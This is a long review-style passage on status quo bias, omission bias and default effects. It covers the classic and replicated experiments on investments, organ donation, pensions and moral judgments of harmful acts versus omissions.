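# Status quo bias, omission bias and asymmetric judgments of action and inaction

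## What acting, omitting and keeping the status quo mean

Someone with status quo bias wrongly favours an existing state of affairs over a change. Someone with omission bias wrongly favours harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from doing something. Psychologists and economists have studied both since the 1980s, mostly by giving people short invented stories and asking them to make a choice or judge someone else's. Many of these experiments find that people lean towards inaction and towards what they already have. It is harder to settle whether they are wrong to do so, and much of the literature is a debate about it.

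Suppose a flu epidemic will kill 10 of every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine prevents the flu but kills 7 of every 10,000 children who receive it. A parent believes both figures and still refuses the vaccine. Many people would apparently do the same. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which participants who were reluctant to vaccinate would accept, on average, a vaccine risk of only about 5 in 10,000 to avoid a flu risk of 10 in 10,000.

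Vaccinating the child would be a commission, which means bringing about an outcome by acting. Leaving the child unvaccinated is an omission, which means not doing something that one could have done and that would have changed the outcome. By this definition, a parent in a country without the vaccine has not omitted to vaccinate, and neither has a parent whose child would have died with or without it.

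The default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. For most parents, the default is that their child is not vaccinated. But if a school vaccinates every pupil whose parents have not returned a form, the default is vaccination, and a reluctant parent has to act. The medical risks are the same in both arrangements.

"Status quo" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean the current state of affairs or the one that will result if nobody intervenes. These differ in the vaccine case because the child is well today but will face the epidemic unprotected without intervention. Researchers also disagree about which feature of the present counts. Baron and Ritov take the status quo to be that all the children are alive, so both options make things worse. In their review of the field, *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020)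 take it to be that the child is unvaccinated, so refusing the vaccine preserves it. Both readings are reasonable, but a claim that the parent "prefers the status quo" is unclear unless it specifies which one it uses.

### Where omission and the status quo come apart

Doing nothing and keeping the status quo differ in many everyday cases, but they are easy to confuse because doing nothing often leaves things as they are. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which named the bias, defined the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision".

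| | The present state continues | The present state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Ignoring a rival's offer and staying with the same phone company | Leaving a house plant unwatered until it dies |
| Acting | Watering the plant so that it stays alive | Signing up with the rival phone company |

A dislike of change and a dislike of acting both favour staying with the phone company, so we can't tell from the choice alone which one caused it. With the plant, they favour different choices, because keeping it alive requires action. The two senses of "status quo" also differ for the plant, since it is alive now but will die if nobody intervenes.

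Most of the early experiments resembled the phone company example. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, wrote scenarios like the plant example, in which change happens unless someone acts. Their participants preferred inaction even when it brought the change. In one scenario, described by Feldman and colleagues, an investment manager decides whether to move an investor's money, and the investor can only object. Participants attributed the most regret to the investor who objected to a move, kept the old shares and lost money. In another task that required no action at all, Ritov and Baron found no preference for the status quo.

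On that evidence, some, but probably not all, of what looks like attachment to the status quo is reluctance to act. Baron and Ritov report that Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo when neither option was an omission, and a preference for omission when neither option was the status quo. In their own 1994 experiments, they also found a preference for the status quo that did not depend on a preference for omission. The usual experiment seems to measure both tendencies at once.

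A default can either preserve the status quo or change it. Shevchenko, von Helversen and Scheibehenne (2014) compared the two kinds in *Change and status quo in decisions with defaults*. Happy participants were more likely than sad ones to go along with a default that preserved the status quo, and less likely to go along with one that changed it. Testing only one kind of default would have missed that the effect of mood depends on which kind people face.

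Labels in published work can also be misleading. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making*, approved a study plan by the psychologists Yam and Feldman, who argue that a well-known experiment on "defaults" in fact measured a preference for the status quo. In that experiment, a builder had already fitted one type of light bulb, and participants decided whether to keep it. The fitted bulbs were an existing state, whereas a default would be something like a box already ticked on the order form. The plan varies the existing state and the default separately.

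### Five related effects

Feldman and colleagues sort the research into several effects, including five relevant here. The status quo effect is the tendency to choose whatever keeps a prior state in place, and the default effect is the tendency to choose whatever applies automatically. The omission effect is a preference for not acting when harm may follow. The action effect is that people expect more regret when a bad outcome follows an action than when it follows inaction. Inaction inertia is the tendency to pass up a decent offer after missing a better one.

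The review uses organ donation to show how the status quo and the default can differ. If someone who is not a registered donor is given a form that enrols everyone who does not object, accepting the default means giving up the status quo. To illustrate inaction inertia, the review describes a study in which all participants considered the same offer, a car with a $500 rebate. Some imagined that they had already missed a $750 rebate, and others that they had missed a $2,500 one. Those who imagined missing the larger rebate were less likely to take the $500.

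The literature also uses "omission bias" for two different findings, which Feldman and colleagues recommend keeping apart. The first is that people choose a more harmful omission over a less harmful act, like the parent who refuses the vaccine. The second is that people condemn a harmful act more than an equally harmful omission. A neutral name for the second finding is the act–omission asymmetry, since calling it a bias assumes that the difference in condemnation is an error.

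### When a preference is a bias

People can have any of these tendencies without being biased. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) uses the word "bias" for choices that depart from a standard of correct choice systematically rather than through random error. Baron's example is that people choose defaults even when another option is equally good or better.

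For a question such as how many people live in a city, the standard is simply the right answer. Decisions are more awkward because, as Baron notes, the right answer usually depends on what the chooser values. So researchers mostly check whether a person's choices fit together, and the main yardstick starts from expected value. To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

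EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If we count only deaths, we expect 10 for every 10,000 unvaccinated children and 7 for every 10,000 vaccinated children. Refusing the vaccine therefore adds an expected three deaths per 10,000 children.

An investment problem from Samuelson and Zeckhauser shows the use and limits of expected value. Participants imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company had a 0.5 chance of gaining 30%, a 0.2 chance of staying level and a 0.3 chance of losing 20%. Their expected return is 0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% − 0.3 × 20% = 9%. Treasury bills offered the same 9% with near certainty. Shares in a high-risk company had a 0.4 chance of doubling, a 0.3 chance of staying level and a 0.3 chance of losing 40%, for an expected return of 28%. A cautious person could still rationally choose the treasury bills. Expected utility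 theory allows for such caution by replacing sums of money with numbers for how much each outcome matters to the chooser, then doing the same arithmetic.

According to the theory, however, labeling an option as the status quo should not affect choices. In other versions of the problem, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four investments, and the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant. The investments' prospects were unchanged, but more people chose an investment when it was the one already in place. Their choices therefore departed from the theory in a predictable direction, toward the status quo.

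Other preferences for the status quo are harder to classify as bias. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they don't count one famous experiment as clear proof of it. Students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% of them then turned down a swap, although chance should have given around half of them the gift they would have liked less. The students may have grown fond of what they were given, and acting on that fondness need not be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord add that fondness doesn't justify the preference when someone is judging what would be best for everyone, because the task then is to get the answer right, not to report a liking.

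A single odd result is also not enough to establish a bias. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, require a deviation to hold across the whole range of cases that the bias's name implies. For example, people tend to think themselves less likely than others to suffer rare misfortunes but more likely than others to suffer common ones, a pattern that doesn't fit a general bias towards optimism. By the same reasoning, someone who favours the status quo only when it is the safer option is showing caution rather than status quo bias.

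Even a systematic error may not be a bias. Thomas Kelly makes systematic departure from a norm central to the concept in his book *Bias*, but a reviewer objects that a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams is incompetent, not biased. Kelly's remark that many biases break a rule of treating like cases alike seems more accurate, at least for the great-uncle's shares, where people treat the same investment differently depending on where the money already is. Kelly also allows "bias" a neutral sense, as in a biased coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this sense, and the word does nearly always imply criticism when used about human decisions.

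Calling a choice biased also requires defending the standard used to judge it. *Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law* (2014) argues, in the context of legal reform, that showing people are mistaken when they diverge from an economic model takes a separate argument, because the divergence may be defensible. The same issue arises in the vaccine case. Baron and Ritov accept that they cannot show that people are breaking a rule they endorse, since the preference for omission persists even when people are aware of it. They call it a bias because it prevents people from achieving their goals, which here presumably means fewer dead children. But a parent may hold that killing a child is worse than letting one die, a version of the philosophical distinction between doing and allowing. For that parent, reducing deaths is not the only goal, so whether the preference is a bias depends on whether the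 distinction is sound.

### Comparing answers

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave each participant only one version of the investment problem and compared the groups' answers, which is called a between-subjects design. Many participants did not notice how the question framed the options, and those who did said that the framing should not make much difference. The design is useful because people cannot adjust their answers to match a version they have never seen. Its drawback is that the inconsistency appears only between groups, not within any one person's answers. The groups therefore have to be alike in other respects, so researchers normally assign people to them at random.

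In a within-subjects design, the same people see all the versions. Baron and Ritov cite a story about John, a tennis player who hopes to beat Ivan Lendl by making him ill. Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, Lendl orders the dressing before John can speak, and John says nothing. Of 33 people who compared the endings, 10 thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought the silence was worse. Because those ten saw both endings, their answer looks more like a considered view than a slip, though it can still be wrong. A drawback of this design is that the comparison may prompt some people to look for a difference and others to suppress one.

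Researchers report how large a difference is with an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. A variant, g, corrects for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A large difference in people's answers can reflect a sound principle as easily as an error. Suppose one group gives a harmful act an average rating of 70 on a 100-point scale of wrongness, another gives the matching omission an average of 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then d = (70 − 60) / 20 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people judging the act rate it higher than the average rating for the omission.

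## Preference for the existing state and for defaults

The great-uncle's investments were one of several problems that Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. The students filled in a questionnaire in class, and no money depended on their answers. They also imagined dividing a road-safety budget, choosing between university jobs and picking the colour of a new car. In the neutral version of a problem, every option was new. In the other versions, one option was already in place and would stay in place if the student did nothing, so the "status quo" was both the existing state and the default.

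Each option took its turn as the status quo. This let the researchers compare how often people chose it when it was already in place, when nothing was, and when something else was. These are the shares for the investments and car colours in the versions with four options:

| Option | This option in place | Nothing in place | Another option in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
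| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Silver car | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| Red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| White car | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| Tan car | 13% | 9% | 2% |

Every option in the table was chosen most often when it was the status quo. The groups were small, however, and the 47% for municipal bonds represents only 9 of 19 people. The gap between the first and last columns was clearly larger than chance would produce for all four colours, but among the investments this was true only of municipal bonds. Across the versions with two, three and four options, the option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version and least popular as an alternative to the status quo in 46 of 66 cases.

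Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with a straight line. If a share N of people choose an option in the neutral version, the share S who choose it as the status quo is roughly:

S = 0.177 + 0.83N

If people would split evenly between two options in the neutral version, they therefore split about 59 to 41 in favor of whichever option is already in place (0.177 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.592). With four equally popular options, the one in place gets about 38% and the others about 20% each. Unpopular options gain the most from being in place. An option that 10% of people would choose in the neutral version rises to 26%, whereas one that 80% would choose rises only to 84%. People with a strong preference mostly follow it whichever option is in place.

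Two other problems measured the size of the status quo effect. In one, students acting as a water commissioner divided a scarce supply between a town and its farmers, after reading how much the town had received in an earlier drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. In the other problem, students imagined running a consulting firm. Some started in an older building and stated how much extra rent they would pay to move to a newer, more convenient one. Others started in the newer building and stated what rent cut would persuade them to move to the older one. The new landlord would cover moving costs in both cases. The first group valued the difference between the buildings at 10.1% of the newer building's rent, and the second group valued it at 22.4%.

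In all these problems the researchers set the status quo, but outside the laboratory people have often chosen it themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested this by having students lease aircraft for a regional airline in two successive years, with no charge for changing the fleet in between. Each year came with a forecast of good or bad business conditions. If people stick to their first choice, those who begin with a bad year should lease fewer aircraft in a good second year than others lease in a good first year. This happened in one version, where 87% chose a large fleet for the good year when it came first and 66% did when it came second. But two of the other three versions showed no significant effect, and in one of those two the differences were in the opposite direction from the prediction. The evidence that people stick to their own earlier choices was weaker than the evidence that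 they stick to a status quo someone else has set.

### The replication and the car colours

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the problems with Americans recruited online. One reason to repeat them was that, by the team's calculation, the original comparisons had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size originally reported. A first sample of 311 people answered the problems about the safety budget and the car. A year later, a second sample of 316 answered those two and the problems about investments and university jobs.

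Three of the four problems again showed a preference for the status quo. Xiao and colleagues measured it with h, an effect size related to d that compares two percentages, where 0.2 is again small and 0.5 medium. For the safety budget, the effect of being the status quo rather than an alternative was at least 0.44 for every option in both samples. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for the jobs and from 0.16 to 0.47 for the investments. Some of the smaller differences were not statistically significant, but they all went in the expected direction.

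The original result for car colours did not replicate. In the first sample, participants did not choose any colour significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. In the second, they did so for red (h = 0.46), but they chose silver-blue less often when it was the status quo than when it wasn't. By contrast, in the original study colour was the only one of these four problems in which every option showed a significant effect.

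Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing the colour takes one word to the dealer and carries no risk. Most people know which colours they like. The status quo was also only two days old, and the dealer had created it by calling to say that a car of that colour was available. The other three problems leave more room for doubt. A new job usually means moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention it. Other people have presumably scrutinised an existing public budget, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that a student might keep the existing split because they assumed somebody had a reason for it.

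So the most robust result came from the problem in which keeping the status quo is easiest to defend, and the failure came from the one in which it is hardest to defend. Xiao and colleagues could not test whether this explains the difference, because they aimed to repeat the problems, not vary them, and a comparison of four problems is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that some of the participants' apparent attachment to the status quo came from guesses about costs and reasons that the question left out.

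### Health plans, pensions and electricity

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. In 1986, 9,185 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health plans, and only about 3% switched in a typical year. They may have liked their plans, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new ones, who had to make a fresh choice. Blue Cross, the largest plan, had 62% of members in 1980, but its share fell as other plans grew. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of those who had joined a plan before 1980 were in Blue Cross, compared with 22.7% of those who joined in 1985 or 1986. Among the youngest group, aged 21 to 31, the figures were 27.4% and 6.4%. Switching would have had to be more than ten times as common to bring the long-standing members' choices close to those of the new members.

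This large gap could have a sensible explanation. Blue Cross let its members choose their own doctor, and those who had belonged for ten years were more likely to have a doctor worth keeping. When a cheaper version of Blue Cross with the same freedom became available in 1985, 466 members of the standard plan switched to it. No rival had a net gain of more than 60 members in any year studied. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that assessing a variant of a familiar plan takes less work than studying several new ones. Employees evidently responded to a better offer when it was easy to understand and let them keep their doctor.

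Their pension data are harder to interpret. American teachers in the TIAA and CREF funds, which had 850,000 members in 1986, could change at no cost how they divided new contributions between a fund made up mostly of bonds and loans and a fund of shares. Only 28% of the members surveyed had ever done so, although they had belonged for an average of 12 years. One in three considered their original split an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Almost half of all members divided their contributions equally. Yet new and long-standing members of the same age chose much the same splits. Even among those aged 60 and over, where the gap was among the widest, 38% of new members and 33% of long-standing ones put everything into the bond fund. If newcomers' preferences hardly change from year to year, long-standing members who never reconsider will have much the same splits as newcomers,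 so the comparison can't show whether inertia left anyone worse off.

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed Californian households about the value of a reliable electricity supply and found a much sharper divide. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, give the main figures. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including their present service, and knew their answers would help determine the electricity company's policy.

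Electricity customers tended to prefer the service they already had, whether or not it was reliable. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their present service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's less reliable service with a 30% cut in rates. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% ranked their present service first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service with a 30% increase. The groups differed little in income and electricity use, and these differences did not seem to explain the result.

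Experience might explain part of the Californian divide, since households that often lose power may have learned to cope. Kahneman and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they reply that nobody has had time to get used to an imaginary inheritance or a mug received a few minutes ago, so habit cannot explain all the evidence. That seems right, although it leaves open how much habit contributed to the divide.

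### Loss aversion, and explanations without error

Kahneman and colleagues attribute these results to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People judge each option by how it differs from a reference point, usually what they have now. For small and moderate sums of money, Kahneman and colleagues estimate that losses weigh about twice as much as gains.

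Suppose two flats cost the same. Flat A is 10 units better for quiet, and flat B is 10 units better for space. Someone who lives in A and considers moving to B would gain 10 units of space and lose 10 of quiet. If losses count double, the move scores:

10 − (2 × 10) = −10

Someone who lives in B would gain 10 units of quiet and lose 10 of space by moving to A, which also comes to −10. Both tenants therefore stay where they are. A newcomer whose present home is as noisy as B and as cramped as A would gain 10 from either flat, and so has no preference between them. Either tenant would move only if the other flat's advantage exceeded 20 units, twice what the tenant would give up.

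In an experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada, some students received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the typical seller wanted $7.12, while the typical chooser valued a mug at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that a third group would pay to buy one. In a related study, 56% of students who had received a pen kept it rather than take two chocolate bars, while only 24% of the other students chose the pen. The owners had not rated the pen as more attractive than the other students had, so they seem to have kept it because they disliked giving it up.

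According to *Reference Point Effects*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, Plott and Zeiler (2005) disputed this, arguing that the gap between buying and selling prices disappears once participants have practised and understand the task. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) found that in Plott and Zeiler's data the gap remained for lottery tickets but not for mugs. Loss aversion also does not easily explain several of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's own problems, including the car colours and the safety budget, which involve no obvious gains or losses. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that loss aversion contributes to the preference for the status quo but is not its only cause.

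Whether loss aversion is a mistake depends partly on how accurately people predict their feelings. If the tenant in flat A really would miss the quiet twice as much as they would enjoy the space, staying is the better choice. If they would stop noticing the street noise within a month, giving the loss of quiet double weight is a forecasting error.

Other explanations involve no error. The simplest is the cost of switching. If a better phone contract saves £40 but changing to it takes £50 worth of time and trouble, the customer should keep the old one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give larger examples, such as typewriter keyboard layouts and American units of measurement, which survive mainly because replacing them would be expensive.

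Searching for an alternative also takes time and effort, so a worker may sensibly keep a poorly paid job if finding a better one would be slow and uncertain. Even when an alternative takes no effort to find, people know less about it than about what they already use, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser show with a model by the economist Schmalensee. Suppose two brands of car each have an 80% chance of being reliable, and a buyer picks one at random. If it proves reliable, the buyer should choose the same brand again, because it is now certain to be reliable while the other still has only an 80% chance. Four out of five buyers will therefore rationally stay with a brand they first picked at random.

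A past choice can also be evidence that an option is good, even after the person has forgotten the reasons for it. Someone who carefully compared eight health plans can reasonably assume that they picked a good one, and not compare them again until something important changes. This assumption is weaker for the pension members who had guessed. Waiting can also be sensible when better information is coming.

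Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude these reasons from their questionnaires, for example by making taxes and fees insignificant, and described all the options in similar detail. They therefore turn to explanations other than rational ones, including loss aversion, expected regret and the wish to justify money already spent. To illustrate the last, they cite the aircraft maker Lockheed, which kept building an unprofitable airliner in the hope of recovering its investment. Lockheed's shares rose 18% the day after it announced that it was cancelling the airliner.

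### Defaults for organ donation, insurance and pensions

A default can influence people even when they have no existing state to protect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Some participants imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they opt out, and others imagined one where nobody is a donor unless they opt in. A third group had to choose without a default. According to *In the Literature* (2005), a summary in a medical ethics journal, 82% agreed to donate under the opt-out rule, 42% under the opt-in rule, and 79% with no default.

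Judging by the third group, the opt-out default hardly raised consent above what people would choose without a default, while the opt-in default nearly halved it. If so, countries that ask people to opt in lose many willing donors. Johnson and Goldstein also argued that defaults should have little or no effect if preferences about donation were strong.

In *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, Kessler and Roth (2014) found that donor registrations fell when California replaced an opt-in question with one that people had to answer either way. This complicates the reading above, because if having no default leads to nearly as much consent as an opt-out default, the change should have produced more donors. People's choices in an imaginary new state were evidently a poor guide to their real registrations.

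Car insurance provided another early test with real choices. New Jersey's default was a cheaper policy that limited the right to sue after an accident, and drivers could pay more for the full right. Pennsylvania's default was the full right, and drivers could give it up to save money. In an experiment by Hershey, Johnson, Meszaros and Robinson (1990), described by Kahneman and colleagues, 53% of participants kept the full right under Pennsylvania's arrangement, while 23% bought it under New Jersey's. The experimenters predicted that more drivers would choose the full right in Pennsylvania than in New Jersey. According to later figures cited in *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023), 75% of Pennsylvania's drivers kept the right to sue and only 20% of New Jersey's bought it. The two states differ in other ways, but in both the experiment and the later figures,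 more people chose the full right when it was the default.

The founding study on pensions is by Madrian and Shea (2001). They followed workers at an American firm that had required employees to sign up for its retirement plan, then began enrolling new employees unless they objected. Far more of the new employees took part, and many kept the contribution rate and investment fund the firm had chosen. The finding mattered because more and more Americans had to arrange their own retirement saving. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* that access to traditional pensions had been falling since the late 1970s, and that plans that leave contributions and investments to the employee had replaced them.

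### The size of default effects

Later studies have mostly confirmed that defaults affect choices, but they have often found smaller effects than the founding studies, especially on the outcomes that policymakers care about. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the organ donation experiment with 1,920 Americans. When participants had to opt out, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 69.7% when there was no default and 62.5% when they had to opt in. The gap between opt-out and opt-in was 11 percentage points, whereas the original study had found a gap of 40. The odds of agreeing, meaning the number who agree for each person who refuses, were 1.67 times as high under opt-out as under opt-in, compared with nearly six times as high in the original.

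The same team also failed to replicate a well-known experiment by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), which asked people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. In the replication, about 61% agreed under either default. The wording mattered far more. When the statement was "Notify me", 91.7% agreed, compared with 28.9% when it was "Do NOT notify me", perhaps in part because some people misread the negative. The original study had only 235 participants across six conditions, so its default effect may have been a fluke.

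Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier default experiments in a meta-analysis and found that defaults had a medium to strong effect overall. The effect varied widely and was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

Researchers later disputed how well nudges work in general. A nudge is any change in how a choice is presented that is meant to steer people without restricting them. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of many kinds of nudge and found defaults among the most effective. Maier and colleagues (2022) replied that the literature suffers from severe publication bias, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and that the average effect looks much weaker after correcting for this bias.

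Applying that correction directly to defaults would be a mistake because the dispute covered every kind of nudge, as Laurens van Gestel points out in a review of Yam and Feldman's study plan. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias among default studies and found, if anything, that large effects were underreported. Szaszi and colleagues (2022), who were also critical of the wider literature, advised against expecting large and consistent effects but named defaults as one of the few exceptions. The drop from 40 points to 11 for organ donation is still a reason to distrust the size of any single early result.

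Randomised trials with real money have found that defaults strongly affect participation. Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied 7,404 employees at two British firms that offered short-term savings accounts funded from wages. Employees were randomly assigned to opt-in or opt-out enrolment. Nine months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher in the opt-out group, and the average balance was £114 higher.

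In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured long-run saving, as distinct from participation, in nine American workplace retirement plans. Some of the plans also had automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate each year unless the employee objects. Automatic enrolment increased saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic escalation by a further 0.3%. InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find* gives an earlier estimate of 2.2% for automatic enrolment.

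The difference arises from what happens after enrolment. Employees often leave their jobs, sometimes before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdraw a large part of their savings when they go. Many also refuse automatic increases in their contributions. Choi and colleagues found that only 40% of employees with automatic escalation accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* compares the saving rates of employees hired before and after firms introduced automatic enrolment and escalation together. The gap would have been 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions about employees' later behaviour, but it was 0.8% given what they actually did.

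Organ donation has a similar gap between signing up and the final result. A default can add people to a donor register, but hospitals also need the staff and equipment to recover and transplant the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that presuming consent is only one of many influences on how many organs people donate and how many lives this saves.

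### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Defaults might work in at least three ways, which Dinner and colleagues (2011) set out to separate in *Partitioning default effects*. First, accepting a default saves people the effort of filling in a form or making up their minds. Second, people can take the default as an implied recommendation. An employee may assume that the firm chose a 3% contribution because 3% is sensible, or a new resident may assume that the state enrols donors because most people approve of donation. Third, the default may become the reference point, so that people see the alternatives as gains and losses relative to it.

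Effort can't explain much of the result in the organ donation experiment, where changing the answer took one click. It probably matters more for pensions, where the alternatives take time to understand. Dinner and colleagues tested the third mechanism with a choice between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones. They proposed that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one by asking themselves about the options in turn. In their account, the default affects which questions people ask first, and so which considerations come to mind. When the researchers changed the questions participants asked themselves, the default effect weakened.

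These mechanisms call for different remedies. As Dinner and colleagues note, if people accept a default because changing it is a chore, making the change easier should reduce the effect. This would not help people who take the default as advice, because they would need to know who set it and why. Whether accepting a default is an error also depends partly on the mechanism. It is reasonable to save effort when little is at stake, or to follow the advice of someone better informed. The case for calling the result a bias is stronger if the default merely changed which thoughts came first.

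Yam and Feldman planned a version of the light-bulb experiments, with 1,500 American participants, that separates the default from the existing state and could show how much each contributes. It is a registered report, which means that reviewers approve the method before the researchers collect any data. Reviewers persuaded Yam and Feldman to drop a third condition about past behaviour and to add neutral versions for comparison. Chambers approved the plan in June 2023, before there were any results. *Choosing to search*, a study of defaults when finding alternatives takes effort, offers some evidence that defaults act as reference points. People who rejected the default tended to find better options, which suggests that those who search differ from those who don't. But the default still had an effect as a reference point when the design removed that difference.

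### Technologies older than oneself

A preference for what already exists may also shape opinions of new technology. Smiley and Fisher (2022) tested whether people think better of a technology that was around before they were born. In their first experiment, as Wu (2025) describes it in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, participants read about aerogel, an extremely light solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Few people know how old aerogel is. Some participants read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. They then rated its effect on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Those who believed aerogel was older than they were gave it higher ratings.

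The experiment keeps the technology constant, so the difference in ratings must come from the date. But the date determines both whether aerogel existed before participants were born and how old it is, and it is 30 years older for the first group than for the second. People have had more time to learn the benefits and dangers of a material that has been in use for decades, so a higher rating could be a sensible inference from its age. It could also reflect what Xiao and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologists Eidelman and Crandall, call a longevity bias, an unthinking assumption that long-standing things are good. Comparing people of different ages who read the same date would better separate the effect of aerogel's age from the effect of its existing before they were born, since it would be equally old for everyone but would predate only some of them. Older and younger people may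 still differ in their views of technology for other reasons.

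## Judging harmful acts worse than harmful omissions

Research on the act–omission asymmetry usually asks people to judge someone who harms another person, either by doing something or by letting the harm happen, whereas most of the experiments on defaults and existing states asked people what they themselves would choose. The best-known act–omission experiments are in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), the source of the story of John, the tennis player with the allergic opponent.

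### The tennis player and the witness

In the full story, John faces Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that the house salad dressing contains the pepper Lendl is allergic to. In one ending, John recommends the dressing before Lendl has chosen. In another, Lendl orders Italian dressing and John talks him into switching to the house dressing. In a third, Lendl orders the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although he knows a warning would make Lendl switch. Lendl gets a stomach ache each time, and John wins. Three more endings are the same except that Lendl wins anyway.

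Fifty-seven students read all six endings, rated John's behaviour from 0 (not immoral) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation) and wrote down their reasons. Of these, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than either kind of recommendation, and one rated it as worse. The researchers cautiously counted the other 19 (33%) as drawing no distinction, including a few who gave different ratings but explained them by a difference in John's motives.

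The same students read about Ellen, who sees a car accident and knows that Lyle, who lives in her town, caused it. To protect Lyle, she either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or tells them nothing. The lie was rated as worse than the silence by 39 students (68%), and none rated the silence as worse. Among students who rated the two differently, the average gap was about 28 points out of 100, with a range of 1 to 70.

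The students also imagined sitting on a jury after Lendl had found out and sued. Their awards followed much the same pattern as their moral ratings. Thirty-four would award Lendl more if John had recommended the dressing than if he had stayed silent, 14 would award the same amount in both cases, and 7 would award nothing in either.

Students who thought the recommendation was worse often said that John did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing than by keeping quiet. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" when he stays silent but just lets it grow. Others said it was Lendl's job to ask about the ingredients, or that Ellen had a right to mind her own business. Several objected to lying but did not count deliberate silence as a lie.

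Those who rated the endings equally tended to say that John's intentions, or his part in causing the illness, were the same in each. Some thought that Ellen had a duty to report the truth, or that misleading people by silence is as bad as lying to them. The two groups therefore shared many values, such as honesty, but disagreed about how far they extend. Spranca and colleagues observe that each principle people used to excuse omissions has a counterpart that condemns omissions.

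They call the asymmetry a bias because they see no morally important difference between an act and an omission when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. They concede that people might make better judgments overall by always respecting the distinction, but they doubt it.

### How far the difference goes

If John stayed silent, he might never have gone through with a recommendation, which would be a good reason to judge him less harshly. The comparison described earlier, in which only 10 of 33 people thought the recommendation was worse, was designed to rule this out. John was about to speak when Lendl ordered, and all 33 agreed that his intention was the same in both endings. In a matching version of Ellen's story, 5 of 33 thought the lie was worse. Both shares were below the original figure of about two thirds, which suggests that doubts about intention explained part of the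 original result. But the researchers had also changed how they asked the question and left out what happened next, so they could not say how much of the result those doubts explained.

Another story tested whether people exaggerate the importance of all actions, including good ones. Sam, a mechanic, sees a train rolling towards some workmen and can switch it to another track, where there are other workmen. Of 32 people with usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train from two men towards three than to leave it heading for three, and none thought the opposite. When the train ended up heading for two men instead of three, 10 people thought switching it was better than leaving it, and 9 thought it was worse. Many participants gave the harmful action extra blame but gave the helpful one no extra credit. If people simply read more intention into actions, the extra credit should have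 matched the extra blame.

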